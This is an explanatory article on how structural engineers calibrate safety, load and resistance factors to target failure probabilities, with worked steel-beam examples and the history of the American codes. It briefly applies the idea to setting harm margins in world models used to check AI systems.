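# Calibrating Safety Factors to Target Failure Probabilities, in Engineering and in AI World Models

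## What is a safety factor, and why tie it to a probability of failure?

A safety factor is the required ratio of a structure's strength to the load its designers expect it to bear. A hook designed to lift one tonne with a safety factor of three must be able to hold three tonnes. Engineers include this margin because they know neither the strength nor the load exactly. Steel may be a little stronger or weaker than its specification, snow lies deeper in some winters than in others, and the equations that convert snow depth into a bending force in a roof beam are simplifications. For a long time, committees of engineers set the margin by judgement and experience. From the 1970s on, structural engineers began to choose an acceptable probability of failure and calculate the margin from it.

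The older practice is called allowable-stress design. An engineer calculates the stress (force per unit of area) that the expected loads produce in each part, and keeps it below a set fraction of the stress at which the material gives way. For steel, that is usually the yield stress, at which the metal begins to deform permanently. The engineer Bruce Ellingwood gives an example in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective for the American standards institute NIST. A designer who keeps the stress under 60% of yield has a safety factor of 1/0.6, or 5/3, so the load could grow by two thirds before the steel yielded. The people who wrote the standard chose 5/3 as a value judgement, and no one knew what risk of failure it left.

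Each material had its own fraction. *NBS Special Publication 577* (1980), published by the same institute under its earlier name, the National Bureau of Standards, lists several: 0.66 of yield for certain steel beams, 0.5 of yield for the reinforcing bars in the 1951 concrete code, and only 0.2 to 0.25 of short-term strength for timber. These fractions imply safety factors from about 1.5 to 5, which reflect the profession's sense of how variable each material was. The method was simple, and structures designed by it generally behaved well. It suits a technology that changes slowly, because engineers can then correct their factors as they gain experience. According to TU Delft's textbook *Probabilistic Design*, a plain factor is also good enough in some other cases, such as when engineers know the loads and strengths precisely or when a failure would do negligible harm.

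### Load, resistance and the distance between them

Engineers attach a probability to a margin by treating both the load and the resistance as uncertain. The load, Q, is the demand on a part, such as the bending moment that snow causes in a beam. The resistance, R, is the part's capacity to bear that demand. A limit state is the condition at which the part counts as having failed, whether or not it collapses. Buckling and fracture are ultimate limit states, which put lives at risk, while a floor that sags or shakes too much has reached a serviceability limit state.

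Failure then means that Q exceeds R. To find its probability, one takes every possible load q, multiplies the chance of that load by the chance that the strength falls below it, and adds up the products:

P(failure) = ∫ F_R(q) f_Q(q) dq

Here f_Q is the probability density of the load and F_R(q) is the probability that the resistance is less than q.

Design codes do not give engineers whole distributions to work with. They give one nominal value for each load and each strength, and it usually differs from the real average. American practice took the load on a flat roof as 0.8 of the snow load on the ground, for instance, when the best estimate from field surveys was nearer 0.5. Two ratios describe how reality departs from the code value. The bias is the real average divided by the nominal value. The coefficient of variation, V, is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a V of 0.10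 means that typical scatter is a tenth of the average. Theodore Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), gave these values for American buildings:

| Quantity | Bias | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Dead load (the structure's own weight and fixtures) | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Live load (people and furniture), 50-year peak | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Snow load, 50-year peak | 0.82 | 0.26 |
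| Wind load, 50-year peak | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Bending strength of a simple steel beam | 1.07 | 0.13 |

The 0.13 for the beam combines three sources of scatter: 0.06 for the gap between theory and laboratory tests, 0.10 for the yield stress of the steel, and 0.05 for the dimensions of the rolled section. Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.13 here. Galambos acknowledged that such figures involve some judgement.

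The fifty years in "50-year peak" is the reference period, the length of time a failure probability covers. A failure probability means little without one, because extreme loads are more likely to occur over a longer period. Surveys of American offices found an average live load of about 12 pounds per square foot at any given moment, compared with a basic code value of 50. Over fifty years, a crowded party or a room stacked with furniture during remodelling will push the peak load far above 12. The National Bureau of Standards used a fifty-year reference period throughout.

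The reliability index, β, sums all this up in one number. Suppose that R and Q both follow lognormal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Then, to a good approximation when the scatter is small,

β = ln(mean R / mean Q) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

The top line measures the margin between average strength and average load, on a logarithmic scale. The bottom line measures the combined uncertainty. β is therefore the number of standard deviations that separate the average case from the point where strength and load are equal. If the bell curve holds, each value of β corresponds to one probability of failure:

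| Reliability index β | Probability of failure in the reference period |
|---|---|
| 1.75 | 1 in 25 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 161 |
| 3.0 | 1 in 741 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 3.8 | 1 in 13,800 |

Vrouwenvelder (2014) gives a rough rule that the probability of failure is about 10 to the power of minus β, for β between 1 and 4. The rule is close at β = 3.0, but at β = 1.75 it gives 1 in 56, which is rather too low.

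These numbers depend substantially on the reference period. A chance of 1 in 741 over fifty years, spread evenly, is about 1 in 37,000 per year, which gives the same beam an annual β of about 4.0. Two values of β can be compared directly only if they use the same period.

Engineers rarely know the true shape of the load and strength distributions, least of all in the far tails, where high loads coincide with low strengths. A National Bureau of Standards study therefore called a probability computed from means and standard deviations alone "notional". It can be used to compare designs, but the study warned against reading it as how often structures fail.

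### One factor, two levels of safety

Suppose two steel beams each have an average strength 2.05 times their average load, and V_R is 0.13 for both. The first carries a fairly predictable load, with V_Q = 0.20, so its combined uncertainty is √(0.13² + 0.20²), or 0.239. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2.05, which is 0.718, by 0.239 gives a β of about 3.0, or a failure probability of roughly 1 in 750. The second carries an erratic load, with V_Q = 0.40, a little more variable than the wind in the table above. Its combined uncertainty is 0.421, which lowers β to about 1.7 and raises the failure probability to about 1 in 22. An engineer who compared only the ratios of strength to load would miss that the second beam is more than thirty times as likely to fail.

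The National Bureau of Standards gave the lognormal shortcut for coefficients of variation below about 0.30, and 0.40 is outside that range. An exact calculation gives the two beams failure probabilities of about 1 in 970 and 1 in 37. Their ratio is slightly smaller than the shortcut gave, but still 26. To make the beam under the erratic load as safe as the other, a designer would have to raise its average strength to more than three times its average load.

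Real buildings show the same effect. The bureau's study describes two concrete roofs designed for the same snow load and the same allowable stress. One is a heavy slab on beams, and the other is a light folded plate, a thin sheet of concrete stiffened by creases. The heavy roof has the lower probability of failure because most of its load is its own weight, which engineers can predict much better than snow. The figures in the first table give a load uncertainty, V_Q, of about 0.10 for a roof whose average load is three parts dead weight to one part snow, and about 0.20 when that ratio is reversed.

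A single safety factor works worst when one load offsets another. In a second example from the National Bureau of Standards, a structure's weight puts 400 pounds per square inch (psi) of compression on its base, while wind puts 500 psi of tension on one edge. The net tension of 100 psi is half the material's tensile strength of 200 psi, so the safety factor is 2. Yet a wind load only 20% higher would raise the wind's tension to 600 psi and the net tension to 200 psi, and the material would fail. According to the study, an earlier investigator attributed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this mechanism.

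β was uneven across designs that met the existing American steel specification. In *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings* (1978), Pinkham and Hansell reported values for simple beams from about 2.6 to 3.4, which correspond to failure probabilities from roughly 1 in 200 to 1 in 3,000. The values were higher where dead load was larger. Galambos designed one two-span beam twice, using two methods that the 1978 specification allowed. The allowable-stress method produced a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot, with a β of 5.6. The plastic method, which counts on the reserve of strength a steel beam keeps after it first yields, produced one weighing 50 pounds per foot, with a β of 3.5. The probability implied by a β of 5.6, about 1 in 100 million, shouldn't be taken literally. But the specification allowed both beams, and an owner who got the heavier one paid for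 24% more steel without anyone having decided that the extra safety was worth it.

### From Freudenthal to the first codes

Engineers began to treat strength and load statistically partly because of work on aircraft. Galambos recalled in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972) that wartime work in the aircraft industry had persuaded engineers that many design quantities were random and that some could be treated statistically. Soon after the Second World War, the professional societies of civil engineers in Britain and the United States each appointed a committee on structural safety that included someone with a background in aircraft design. The committees reported in 1955 and 1956.

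Much of the theory came from Alfred Freudenthal, who had been writing on the safety of structures since the mid-1940s and joined Columbia University in 1949. Columbia Engineering calls him the father of structural reliability (*Father of Structural Reliability*). Freudenthal (1956), in *Safety and the Probability of Structural Failure*, outlined how to calculate safety factors from costs and the expected variation in loads and strengths. In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962), he argued that the safety factor is a statistical distribution, because it is the ratio of strength to load and both are uncertain. Any single value only marks where that distribution lies. He considered the probability of failure the only rational measure of safety and wanted it to replace the conventional factor.

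Some code writers had already split the single safety factor into several without waiting for the theory. Lenkei records that Hungary made a method with separate partial factors a national regulation in December 1950. The Soviet Union and the American Concrete Institute also moved to multiple factors. Separate factors let engineers put a larger margin on an unpredictable load than on a predictable one, though the committees still chose the numbers by intuition.

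A shortage of data kept the two lines of work apart. Freudenthal's approach required the full probability distributions of load and strength, and as late as 1972 Galambos wrote that these were not fully available even for common quantities like the yield stress of steel. He regarded fully probabilistic design as an unattainable ideal. C. Allin Cornell's *A Probability-Based Structural Code* (1969) offered a practical way around the problem, proposing a code whose theory needed only means and standard deviations, which engineers could estimate from modest samples. Cornell also assigned coefficients of variation to "professional" uncertainties, such as workmanship and simplified methods of analysis. The calculation therefore treated a committee's doubt about its own equations in the same way as measured scatter in the strength of steel. This made the method usable, but it also meant that part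 of every β would rest on opinion.

Canada issued the first steel design specification based on this approach in 1974, and its 1975 national building code offered limit states design as an option. The new method sometimes saved 10% or more of the steel by weight compared with the older one, according to *Limit States Design of Steel Structures in Canada* (1984). But the old rules still influenced the new ones. *Limit States Basis for Cold-Formed Steel Design* (1976) describes how the strength factors for one Canadian standard came from two independent methods, one probabilistic and one that reproduced the average safety factor of the old rules.

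In the United States, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis began work in 1969 on load and resistance factor design (LRFD), which multiplies loads by factors usually above one and strength by a factor below one. They had a draft specification for steel buildings by 1978, and *Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel* (1978) explained its probabilistic basis. In the early version that Pinkham and Hansell presented, a steel bar in tension had to satisfy

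0.9 × yield strength ≥ 1.1 × (1.1 × dead load + 1.4 × live load)

The 0.9 allows for uncertain strength, and the 1.1 outside the bracket allows for errors in structural analysis. The live load has a larger factor than the dead load because it is harder to predict. The designer does not have to work with probabilities, because the researchers already chose a value of β and computed the factors from it.

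A world model used to check an AI system is a mathematical description of what would happen if the system took a given action. The model may be wrong, so the people who build it must also decide how far to raise an estimate of harm above the model's best guess. They can set that margin by judgement, as the committees behind the 5/3 did, or try to derive it from a probability of failure they are prepared to accept.

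## How are load and resistance factors computed from a target?

In load and resistance factor design, a designer checks each part of a structure against one inequality:

φR_n ≥ Σγ_iQ_i

R_n is the nominal resistance, the strength that the code's formula gives for the part. The resistance factor φ (phi) reduces it. Each Q_i is the effect of one nominal load, which has its own load factor γ_i (gamma). The part passes if its reduced strength is at least as large as the sum (Σ) of the factored loads. The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structures, use the same kind of check, except that the designer divides the strength by a partial factor above one.

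Committees compute φ and γ in advance from a target β and the bias and coefficient of variation of the strength and each load. But β measures the whole margin between strength and load, while the inequality has a separate number for each side, so most of the method consists of dividing that margin between the two sides.

### Splitting one margin between strength and load

The division is easiest to follow when strength and load both have normal (bell-shaped) distributions. With σ for the standard deviation,

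β = (mean R − mean Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

To reach a target β, the average strength must therefore exceed the average load by β√(σ_R² + σ_Q²). Engineers split the square root with two sensitivity factors:

s_R = σ_R / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²) and s_Q = σ_Q / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

The squares of these factors add up to one, and the square root equals s_Rσ_R + s_Qσ_Q. Putting that sum in place of the root, and moving the strength terms to the left, gives

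mean R × (1 − s_RβV_R) ≥ mean Q × (1 + s_QβV_Q)

The left side is a lowered strength and the right side is a raised load, and engineers call both design values. The quantity that varies more has the larger sensitivity factor and is assigned more of the margin. When a part just meets the target, the two design values are equal and mark the design point, which is the most likely combination of strength and load at which the part fails.

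In *Calibration*, Köhler (2020) works through the example of a rod in tension. The coefficient of variation is 0.10 for the material's strength and 0.34 for the load, and the target β is 3.8. To reach that target, the rod's average strength has to be about 2.6 times the average load. At the design point, the load is twice its average and the strength is a little under a quarter below its average. The sensitivity factors are 0.79 for the load and 0.62 for the strength.

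The two sides of the last inequality aren't independent, because the factor s_R contains σ_Q. Computing the design value of the strength therefore requires knowing how variable the load is. A committee that writes rules for steel doesn't have that information, because it doesn't know whether a given beam will carry snow or office furniture.

The Eurocodes deal with this by fixing the sensitivity factors at 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for the main load, whatever the structure. The squares of 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 1.13, and the excess over one gives designs some margin. For normal distributions, a design reaches its target β if the standard deviation of the load is between about 0.4 and 1.8 times that of the strength, and falls short otherwise. Within that range, β can exceed the target by up to 6%, so a target of 3.8 may produce 4.04.

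The researchers who wrote the American steel rules started from the lognormal formula for β. They replaced its square root, √(V_R² + V_Q²), with 0.55 times the sum of the coefficients of variation. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the strength terms and the load terms then separate completely. Pinkham and Hansell give the result:

φ = (R_m/R_n) × exp(−0.55βV_R)

γ = 1 + 0.55βV

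R_m/R_n is the strength bias. The load factor γ multiplies the average load, so a code that uses nominal loads must also multiply γ by the load bias. A third factor, exp(0.55βV), multiplies the whole load side to cover errors in structural analysis, such as treating a three-dimensional frame as a flat one.

The constant 0.55 came from numerical studies at Washington University. It would be too small if strength and load were the only terms, because √(x² + y²) is at least about 0.71(x + y). The steel rule could still reach its target because the analysis factor supplied part of the margin.

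### Other distributions, and several loads at once

These formulas use only averages and coefficients of variation, but many real loads have lopsided distributions, with a long tail of rare high values. The condition for failure also often multiplies or divides variables instead of subtracting one from another. The National Bureau of Standards used a steel beam to show how a simple method fails in such cases. The beam carries a fixed bending moment of 1,140 kip-inches (a kip is 1,000 pounds). Its strength is its yield stress, which averages 38 kips per square inch, multiplied by its section modulus, which averages 54 cubic inches and measures how well the cross-section's shape resists bending.

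An engineer can define failure of this beam as its strength being less than the moment, or as the stress in it exceeding the yield stress. These are physically the same event, but approximating each equation around the average values gives a β of 3.97 for the strength version and 4.28 for the stress version.

First-order reliability methods remove the discrepancy. They measure each variable in standard deviations from its mean, which puts the average case at the origin of a graph. The combinations at which the part just fails form a line or surface, and β is the shortest distance from the origin to that surface. The point on the surface closest to the origin is called the design point. Rewriting the equation doesn't move the surface, so β stays the same. For the bureau's beam, β is 5.14. At the design point, the yield stress has dropped from 38 to 24.2 and the section modulus from 54 to 47.1,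 and their product is 1,140.

A computer finds the design point by repeated calculation. The bureau's program started from a guess of 3.0 for β, reached 5.00 on the next pass and then settled at 5.14. If a variable did not follow a normal distribution, the program replaced its distribution with a normal curve that had the same height at the current design point and the same probability of a value below that point. When the point moved, the program fitted a new curve. The bureau reports that the procedure normally takes five passes or fewer.

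Each load or resistance factor is the variable's value at the design point divided by its nominal value in the code. A load factor of 1.6 means that the load in the most likely failure is 1.6 times its nominal value.

The method is still an approximation, called "first-order" because it treats the failure surface as flat near the design point. According to the National Bureau of Standards, the resulting error is small compared with the uncertainty in the input data, except where the surface curves sharply, as in some buckling problems. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) lists three ways the search can go wrong: it may not converge, it may converge on a point that is not the nearest one, or it may find the right point on a surface too curved for the approximation. Engineers notice when a search doesn't converge, but they can miss the other two errors. The method also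 can't correct a wrong assumption about the shape of a distribution.

Buildings also carry several changing loads that rarely peak together. The National Bureau of Standards used an approximation called Turkstra's rule, which assumes that the worst total occurs when one load is at its lifetime peak and the others are at whatever level they have at that moment. A beam under dead, live and wind load then needs two checks, one with peak live load and everyday wind, and one with peak wind and everyday live load. The rule can understate the danger when two loads come close to their peaks at once, but the bureau judged it a good approximation in many practical cases.

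Ravindra and Galambos (1975), in *Load factors for wind and snow loads*, show where one of these load factors came from. They built up the uncertainty in wind pressure from four sources: 0.16 for the peak wind speed, 0.12 for gusts, 0.10 for the shape of the building and 0.10 for its exposure to the wind. They had no adequate data on exposure and assumed the figure. Pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so the 0.16 counts double, and the combined coefficient of variation is

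√((2 × 0.16)² + 0.12² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.37

With a β of 3.0, the load factor is 1 + 1.65 × 0.37, or about 1.6. The guess about exposure matters little, because most of the sum comes from wind speed. If the other three figures were all 0.15, the factor would rise only to about 1.7. Ordinary daily wind has a higher load factor, 2.3, because it varies more relative to its average. But that average is only 7% of the fifty-year pressure in the code, so the factored load is still small.

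The load combinations that the National Bureau of Standards proposed in 1980 follow the same pattern. For dead load D, live load L and wind load W, they include

1.2D + 1.6L

1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L

0.9D − 1.3W

In the second line, 0.5L is the everyday live load present when the wind peaks. The third line covers cases in which a structure's weight holds it down against the wind. The danger then is that the structure weighs less than the designer expected, so the dead load has a factor below one. A single safety factor could not account for this, which is why it worked so badly for loads that offset each other. The wind factor here is 1.3 instead of 1.6 partly because it applies to a nominal load that is higher than the average fifty-year peak Ravindra and Galambos used. The bureau also aimed at a lower β for wind.

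### One steel beam from start to finish

In this example, a steel floor beam spans 30 feet between simple supports, and the next beams are 10 feet away on either side. The code gives a dead load and a live load of 50 pounds per square foot each, so each load puts 500 pounds on every foot of the beam. The largest bending moment is the load per foot times the square of the span, divided by 8, which is 56.25 kip-feet for each load.

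The biases and coefficients of variation are those that Galambos gave for simple steel beams and for dead and live load. With a target β of 3.0, which code writers took from the reliability of existing designs, the factors are

φ = 1.07 × exp(−0.55 × 3.0 × 0.13) = 0.86

γ for dead load = 1.05 × (1 + 0.55 × 3.0 × 0.10) = 1.22

γ for live load = 1.00 × (1 + 0.55 × 3.0 × 0.25) = 1.41

Adding the analysis factor of 1.1 from the early steel rule gives the design check:

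0.86R_n ≥ 1.1 × (1.22D + 1.41L)

Inserting the two moments gives a required nominal strength of 189 kip-feet. For steel with a specified yield stress of 36 kips per square inch, the beam's section modulus must be at least 63 cubic inches. The designer would look in a steel handbook for a light beam that meets this requirement.

Does this beam have a β of 3.0? Its average strength is 1.07 × 189, or about 202 kip-feet. The average load is 1.05 × 56.25 + 56.25, or about 115 kip-feet, with a coefficient of variation of 0.13. The lognormal formula gives

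β = ln(202/115) / √(0.13² + 0.13²) = 3.0

to one decimal place, so the design meets its target. Without the analysis factor, β would have been only 2.5. Galambos's load statistics already include some error in structural analysis, so in this example the 1.1 mainly makes up for the low constant of 0.55.

Now suppose the floor has the same total load, but with 25 pounds per square foot of dead load and 75 of live load. The same rule requires a slightly stronger beam, with a nominal strength of 196 kip-feet. But live load is harder to predict than dead load, so the coefficient of variation of the total load rises to 0.19 and β falls to 2.7. The probability of failure over fifty years rises from about 1 in 830 to about 1 in 270, even though both designs follow the rule exactly.

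The next table extends the comparison to other mixes and adds two rules. One is the single factor of 1.7 that the 1978 American specification applied to all loads in plastic design. The other combines the 1980 load factors, 1.2 and 1.6, with the φ of 0.85 that Galambos tentatively recommended for beams. All β values come from the lognormal formula and the same statistics.

| Live load divided by dead load | β with a single factor of 1.7 | β with the factors computed above | β with 1.2D + 1.6L and φ = 0.85 |
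|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Under the single factor, β varies by 0.9 across the table. The computed factors cut this variation by about half, and the 1980 factors cut it to about 0.2, but they leave β slightly below 3.0 everywhere. The 1980 factors give a flatter β because they put relatively more of the margin on the live load. The researchers who chose them considered many kinds of structure together.

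### One set of factors for a whole code

A design code covers thousands of different designs with a few factors, so code writers cannot simply solve for the factors that suit one beam. Even for one beam, more than one set of factors meets the target. Köhler designs a six-metre beam that carries its own weight and a variable load at the centre, with an annual target β of 4.2. Partial factors of 1.05 for strength, 1.34 for weight and 1.44 for the variable load produce almost exactly the same beam as factors of 1.18, 1.10 and 1.31.

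The choice between such sets matters once the span changes. The bending moment from the beam's own weight grows with the square of the span, while the moment from the central load grows only in proportion to it. A longer beam therefore has a different mix of loads, and factors that were exact at six metres are wrong at other lengths. Calibration looks for the set that does best over the whole range. Its usual form is to choose the factors that minimise

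Σw_k(β_k − β_target)²

The committee first picks representative designs, numbered by k. For each trial set of factors, it sizes every design to just pass the rule and computes the resulting reliability β_k. It then squares the gap between each β_k and the target, multiplies the square by a weight w_k that is larger for more common kinds of design, and adds up the results. A computer varies the factors until this total is as small as possible.

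Köhler obtained partial factors of 1.08, 1.38 and 1.35 for his beam at a range of spans, and the sum of squared gaps was 0.026. When he used one overall safety factor instead, the best value was 2.20, but the sum was 1.88, about seventy times as large. Changing the overall factor raises or lowers the reliability of every beam together. With separate factors, the committee can also raise the reliability of long beams relative to short ones, and so make reliability more even across spans.

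Köhler also describes an exercise of this type for the revision of the Eurocodes, with 540 representative designs that combined six material strengths, three kinds of variable load, three splits of the permanent load and ten ratios of variable to permanent load. The weights were 40% for structural steel, 25% for reinforcing bars, 15% for concrete, 10% for masonry and 10% for the two kinds of timber together. The analysts adjusted only the load factors. This made β more even within each material but did not address the differences between materials, which would have required new strength factors.

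Because the gaps are squared, a design with a β of 2.5 counts as exactly as bad as one with a β of 3.5 when the target is 3.0. Their failure probabilities are 1 in 161 and 1 in 4,300, which average about 1 in 310, more than twice the 1 in 741 for a β of 3.0. So a code can hit its target β on average and still allow more failures than the target implies. Vrouwenvelder mentions an alternative that avoids this by requiring the average failure probability to stay below the target failure probability. However, Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, reports that different penalty formulas lead to much the same factors, and that the choice of target has far more influence.

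A committee could remove the remaining scatter by publishing separate factors for every span and every mix of loads. Köhler computed such factors for his beam and called the approach impractical. Designers would have to look up each extra factor, and the simple check is appealing because it works for nearly any ordinary structure. When a structure is unusual enough for the scatter to matter, engineers can skip the factors and compute its β directly.

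The American committees accepted still more scatter in return for simplicity. The National Bureau of Standards expected that separate calibrations for steel, concrete and timber would give different load factors for the same load. A building with concrete floors, a steel frame and aluminium outer walls would then need several versions of each load. The bureau therefore proposed one set of load factors for all materials and left each material's committee to choose matching values of φ. For the beam in the worked example, load factors of 1.2 and 1.6 and a β of 3.0 give a φ of 0.84, close to the recommended 0.85. Galambos's other tentative values include 0.75 for columns of rolled steel, 0.90 for bars that yield in tension and 0.70 for bars that fracture. He also wrote that probability theory alone does not produce the factors, and that judgement and experience play a crucial role.

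### Smaller factors for smaller uncertainty

As in Cornell's proposal, the coefficients of variation in these formulas combine real scatter with engineers' uncertainty about their own equations. The National Bureau of Standards distinguished the two by asking whether more information would materially reduce the uncertainty. Where data were scarce, it allowed engineers to estimate the coefficient of variation from experience. For example, engineers who believe that 95% of values lie within a certain range can take the standard deviation to be about a quarter of that range's width.

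Reducing either kind of uncertainty reduces the required margin. If the coefficient of variation for the steel beam's strength fell from 0.13 to 0.10, φ would rise from 0.86 to 0.91, and a beam with about 5% less nominal strength would meet the same target.

Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, calculated how much quality control could save in this way for a masonry wall. They treated inspection as a filter that weak or uneven batches of blocks are less likely to pass, so the blocks that reach the building site are more uniform than those that left the production line. They used the test rules and an assumed starting distribution to compute how much more uniform the accepted blocks would be.

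They then converted the lower scatter into a smaller partial factor. In the European format, with the fixed sensitivity factor of 0.8 and a target β of 3.8, the partial factor for strength is proportional to exp((0.8 × 3.8 − 1.645)V), or roughly exp(1.4V). The formula subtracts 1.645 because the nominal strength is already set low enough that only one sample in twenty falls below it. If quality control lowers V by ΔV, the partial factor can shrink by a factor of exp(1.4ΔV).

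Two rounds of checks lowered the coefficient of variation from 0.25 to 0.18 for block strength and from 0.47 to 0.34 for errors in the wall's straightness. The scatter in the whole wall's strength fell from 0.20 to 0.15, and the partial factor fell from 1.5 to about 1.40, or 1.38 on a more pessimistic estimate of the original scatter. Bakeer and Jäger estimate that this could save around 8% of the material. These reductions come from a simulation of one wall, so they are more useful as an illustration of the adjustment than as a estimate of what builders would actually save.

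Checking the mortar barely changed the partial factor. The scatter in mortar strength fell from 0.27 to 0.20, about as much as the scatter for the blocks, but the wall's strength depends only weakly on the mortar's. Even perfectly uniform mortar would lower the partial factor only from 1.50 to about 1.49.

A margin can also shrink without any change to the structure. AISI (2018), the trade association of American steel producers, published recalculated resistance factors for columns made of cold-formed steel, which manufacturers bend into shape from thin sheet. Engineers had begun to predict the strength of these columns with the Direct Strength Method, a newer technique whose predictions are statistically better. The new factors were higher, so designers could count on more of each column's predicted strength.

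## Where did the target values come from?

Engineers took most of their target values from existing structures. They calculated β for designs that the older codes allowed and used the typical values as targets for the new codes. They set other targets by comparing the cost of extra strength with the money and lives it would save.

### What β did the old codes give?

The American targets for buildings come from the National Bureau of Standards' *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (Special Publication 577, 1980). The American standard A58 set the design loads for buildings, while separate committees wrote the strength rules for steel, concrete, timber and masonry. Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell wrote the study to give all the committees one set of load factors.

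They first used the same method to compute β for common members, such as beams, columns, walls and welds, sized according to the codes of 1979. They then looked at how β changed with the material, the type of failure, the mix of loads and the location. They used the typical values to choose targets and derive load factors. Finally, they drew charts that each materials committee could use to find the resistance factor φ for the β it wanted.

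| Member that just met the codes of 1979 | Loads | β over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | Dead and live | 2.5 |
| Steel beam | Dead and snow | 2.9 |
| Reinforced concrete beam, bending | Dead and live | 2.8 |
| Reinforced concrete beam, shear, with the minimum shear reinforcement | Dead and live | 2.0 |
| Reinforced concrete column with separate ties | Dead and live | 3.4 |
| Glued-laminated timber beam | Dead and live | 2.2 to 2.6 |
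| Brick wall, inspected workmanship | Dead and live | 7.4 |
| The same brick wall, uninspected | Dead and live | 4.7 |
| Steel beam in Boston | Dead, live and earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in Los Angeles | Dead, live and earthquake | 1.5 |

Across the study, β ranged from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to over 7 for certain masonry walls. But many members in bending or compression had a β between 2.5 and 3.0 under the most common loads, and engineers generally agreed that such designs were satisfactory. The bureau's team chose targets of 3.0 for dead load combined with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquake.

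The new rules were meant to produce much the same buildings overall, because committees change codes cautiously. The targets were slightly stricter than existing practice for members carrying mostly variable load and slightly laxer for those carrying mostly permanent load.

The materials committees did not have to follow the targets. The team ran sample calculations for masonry walls with targets as high as 7.5. Its concrete examples used 3.0 for members that would bend visibly before failing and 3.5 for those that would break suddenly.

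Some targets were loosely reasoned, such as the one for connections in steel buildings. In the steel rules that Ravindra and Galambos had proposed, a connection's failure probability was about 300 times lower than a member's. The National Bureau of Standards team described this figure as arbitrary. Applied to a β of 3.0, it gives about 4.5, the value they used for welds and most bolts.

Making connections safer than members adds little to the price because, according to the National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation*, most of the cost of a connection is fabrication, not material. Strong connections also ensure that the member fails first. But these reasons don't determine how much safer connections should be. The report gives a β of about 4.0 for connections, which would make them only about 40 times safer than members.

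### Why were the wind and earthquake targets lower?

A β of 2.5 allows nearly five times the failure probability of a β of 3.0, and a β of 1.75 allows about thirty times as much. The lower values came from the old codes, which let designers raise the allowable stress by a third when wind or earthquake acted together with other loads, on the reasoning that the loads would probably not all peak at once. Where wind was the main load, this allowance brought β down to about 2. Earthquake loads also varied far more than wind loads, with a coefficient of variation above 1.00, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for wind.

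The bureau's team suspected that the gap was partly an artefact of the calculation. A crowd or a stack of furniture loads one part of a floor, but wind and earthquakes load the whole building, so many members share the force and are unlikely to all be weak. The outer walls also carry some of the force. The team left these effects out of the calculation because it had no good way to quantify them. It added that buildings did not seem to be having problems with wind or earthquakes.

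The team also thought the profession as a whole should make the decision. Engineers could show by analysis or tests that the usual wind and earthquake calculations were conservative, or show that the safety level for gravity loads was needlessly high. They could also explain why a lower safety level was appropriate for wind and earthquakes, or raise the loads or load factors. The team saw arguments for and against each option and left the old levels in place.

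The argument about shared loads is plausible, but the team did not estimate how much it would raise β. Their appeal to experience is stronger for wind than for earthquakes, because many buildings have survived severe storms but few have been through the earthquake they were designed for. American codes later adopted a separate earthquake target, a 1% chance of collapse in fifty years.

### From targets to load factors

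The team chose load factors that minimised a weighted sum of squared gaps from the targets, measuring each gap in required strength instead of β. For steel beams, they gave 35% of the weight to designs with twice as much live load as dead load, and 10% to designs with half as much. These weights were best estimates made without extensive data, but the results depended more on the range of load ratios included than on how each was weighted.

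The mathematically optimal factor for dead load was about 1.10, but the team used 1.2 because they doubted that the profession would accept such a low number. With the dead-load factor fixed at 1.2, the optimal live-load factor was 2.10 for steel beams and 1.83 or 1.61 for concrete beams, depending on the grade of the reinforcing steel. The team wanted a single factor for live load and snow, and a φ for beams of about 0.80 to 0.85. Both 1.6 and 1.7 met these conditions, and they chose 1.6 to give the materials committees a little more room in setting φ.

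Choosing a live load factor of 1.6 instead of the optimal 2.10 weakened steel beams only slightly, because φ also fell, from 0.96 to 0.78. The strength a beam needs to carry live load depends on the load factor divided by φ, which fell from 2.19 to 2.05.

With S for snow and E for earthquake, the full set of combinations was

1.4D

1.2D + 1.6L

1.2D + 1.6S + (0.5L or 0.8W)

1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L

1.2D + 1.5E + (0.5L or 0.2S)

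0.9D − (1.3W or 1.5E)

The first line applies when there is almost no live load. The last line, for loads that offset each other, was another compromise with existing practice. A wind factor of 1.5 would have given a β of 2.5, the same as for other wind combinations, but it would have been stricter than the old codes. So the team aimed for a β of 2.0 and kept the wind factor at 1.3.

For a representative group of steel beams, β ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules and from 2.5 to 3.0 under the new ones, with a φ of 0.85. The new rules made safety more uniform across the beams but barely changed its average level. A typical floor beam needed 4% less strength than before, and a typical roof beam needed 4% more.

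### Bridges, Europe and existing structures

American bridge engineers also derived their target from past designs. In *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), an ASPIRE magazine column on the national bridge code, Dennis Mertz explains that code writers analysed a sample of bridges designed under the previous rules. On average, a girder had a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000, or a β of 3.5, which became the target for the code's first edition in 1994. Some short bridges had a β of only 1.5, a failure probability of about 6 in 100, but engineers did not consider them unsafe. These figures are for single girders. Most bridges are safer than any one of their girders, because a girder that begins to yield passes load through the deck to its neighbours.

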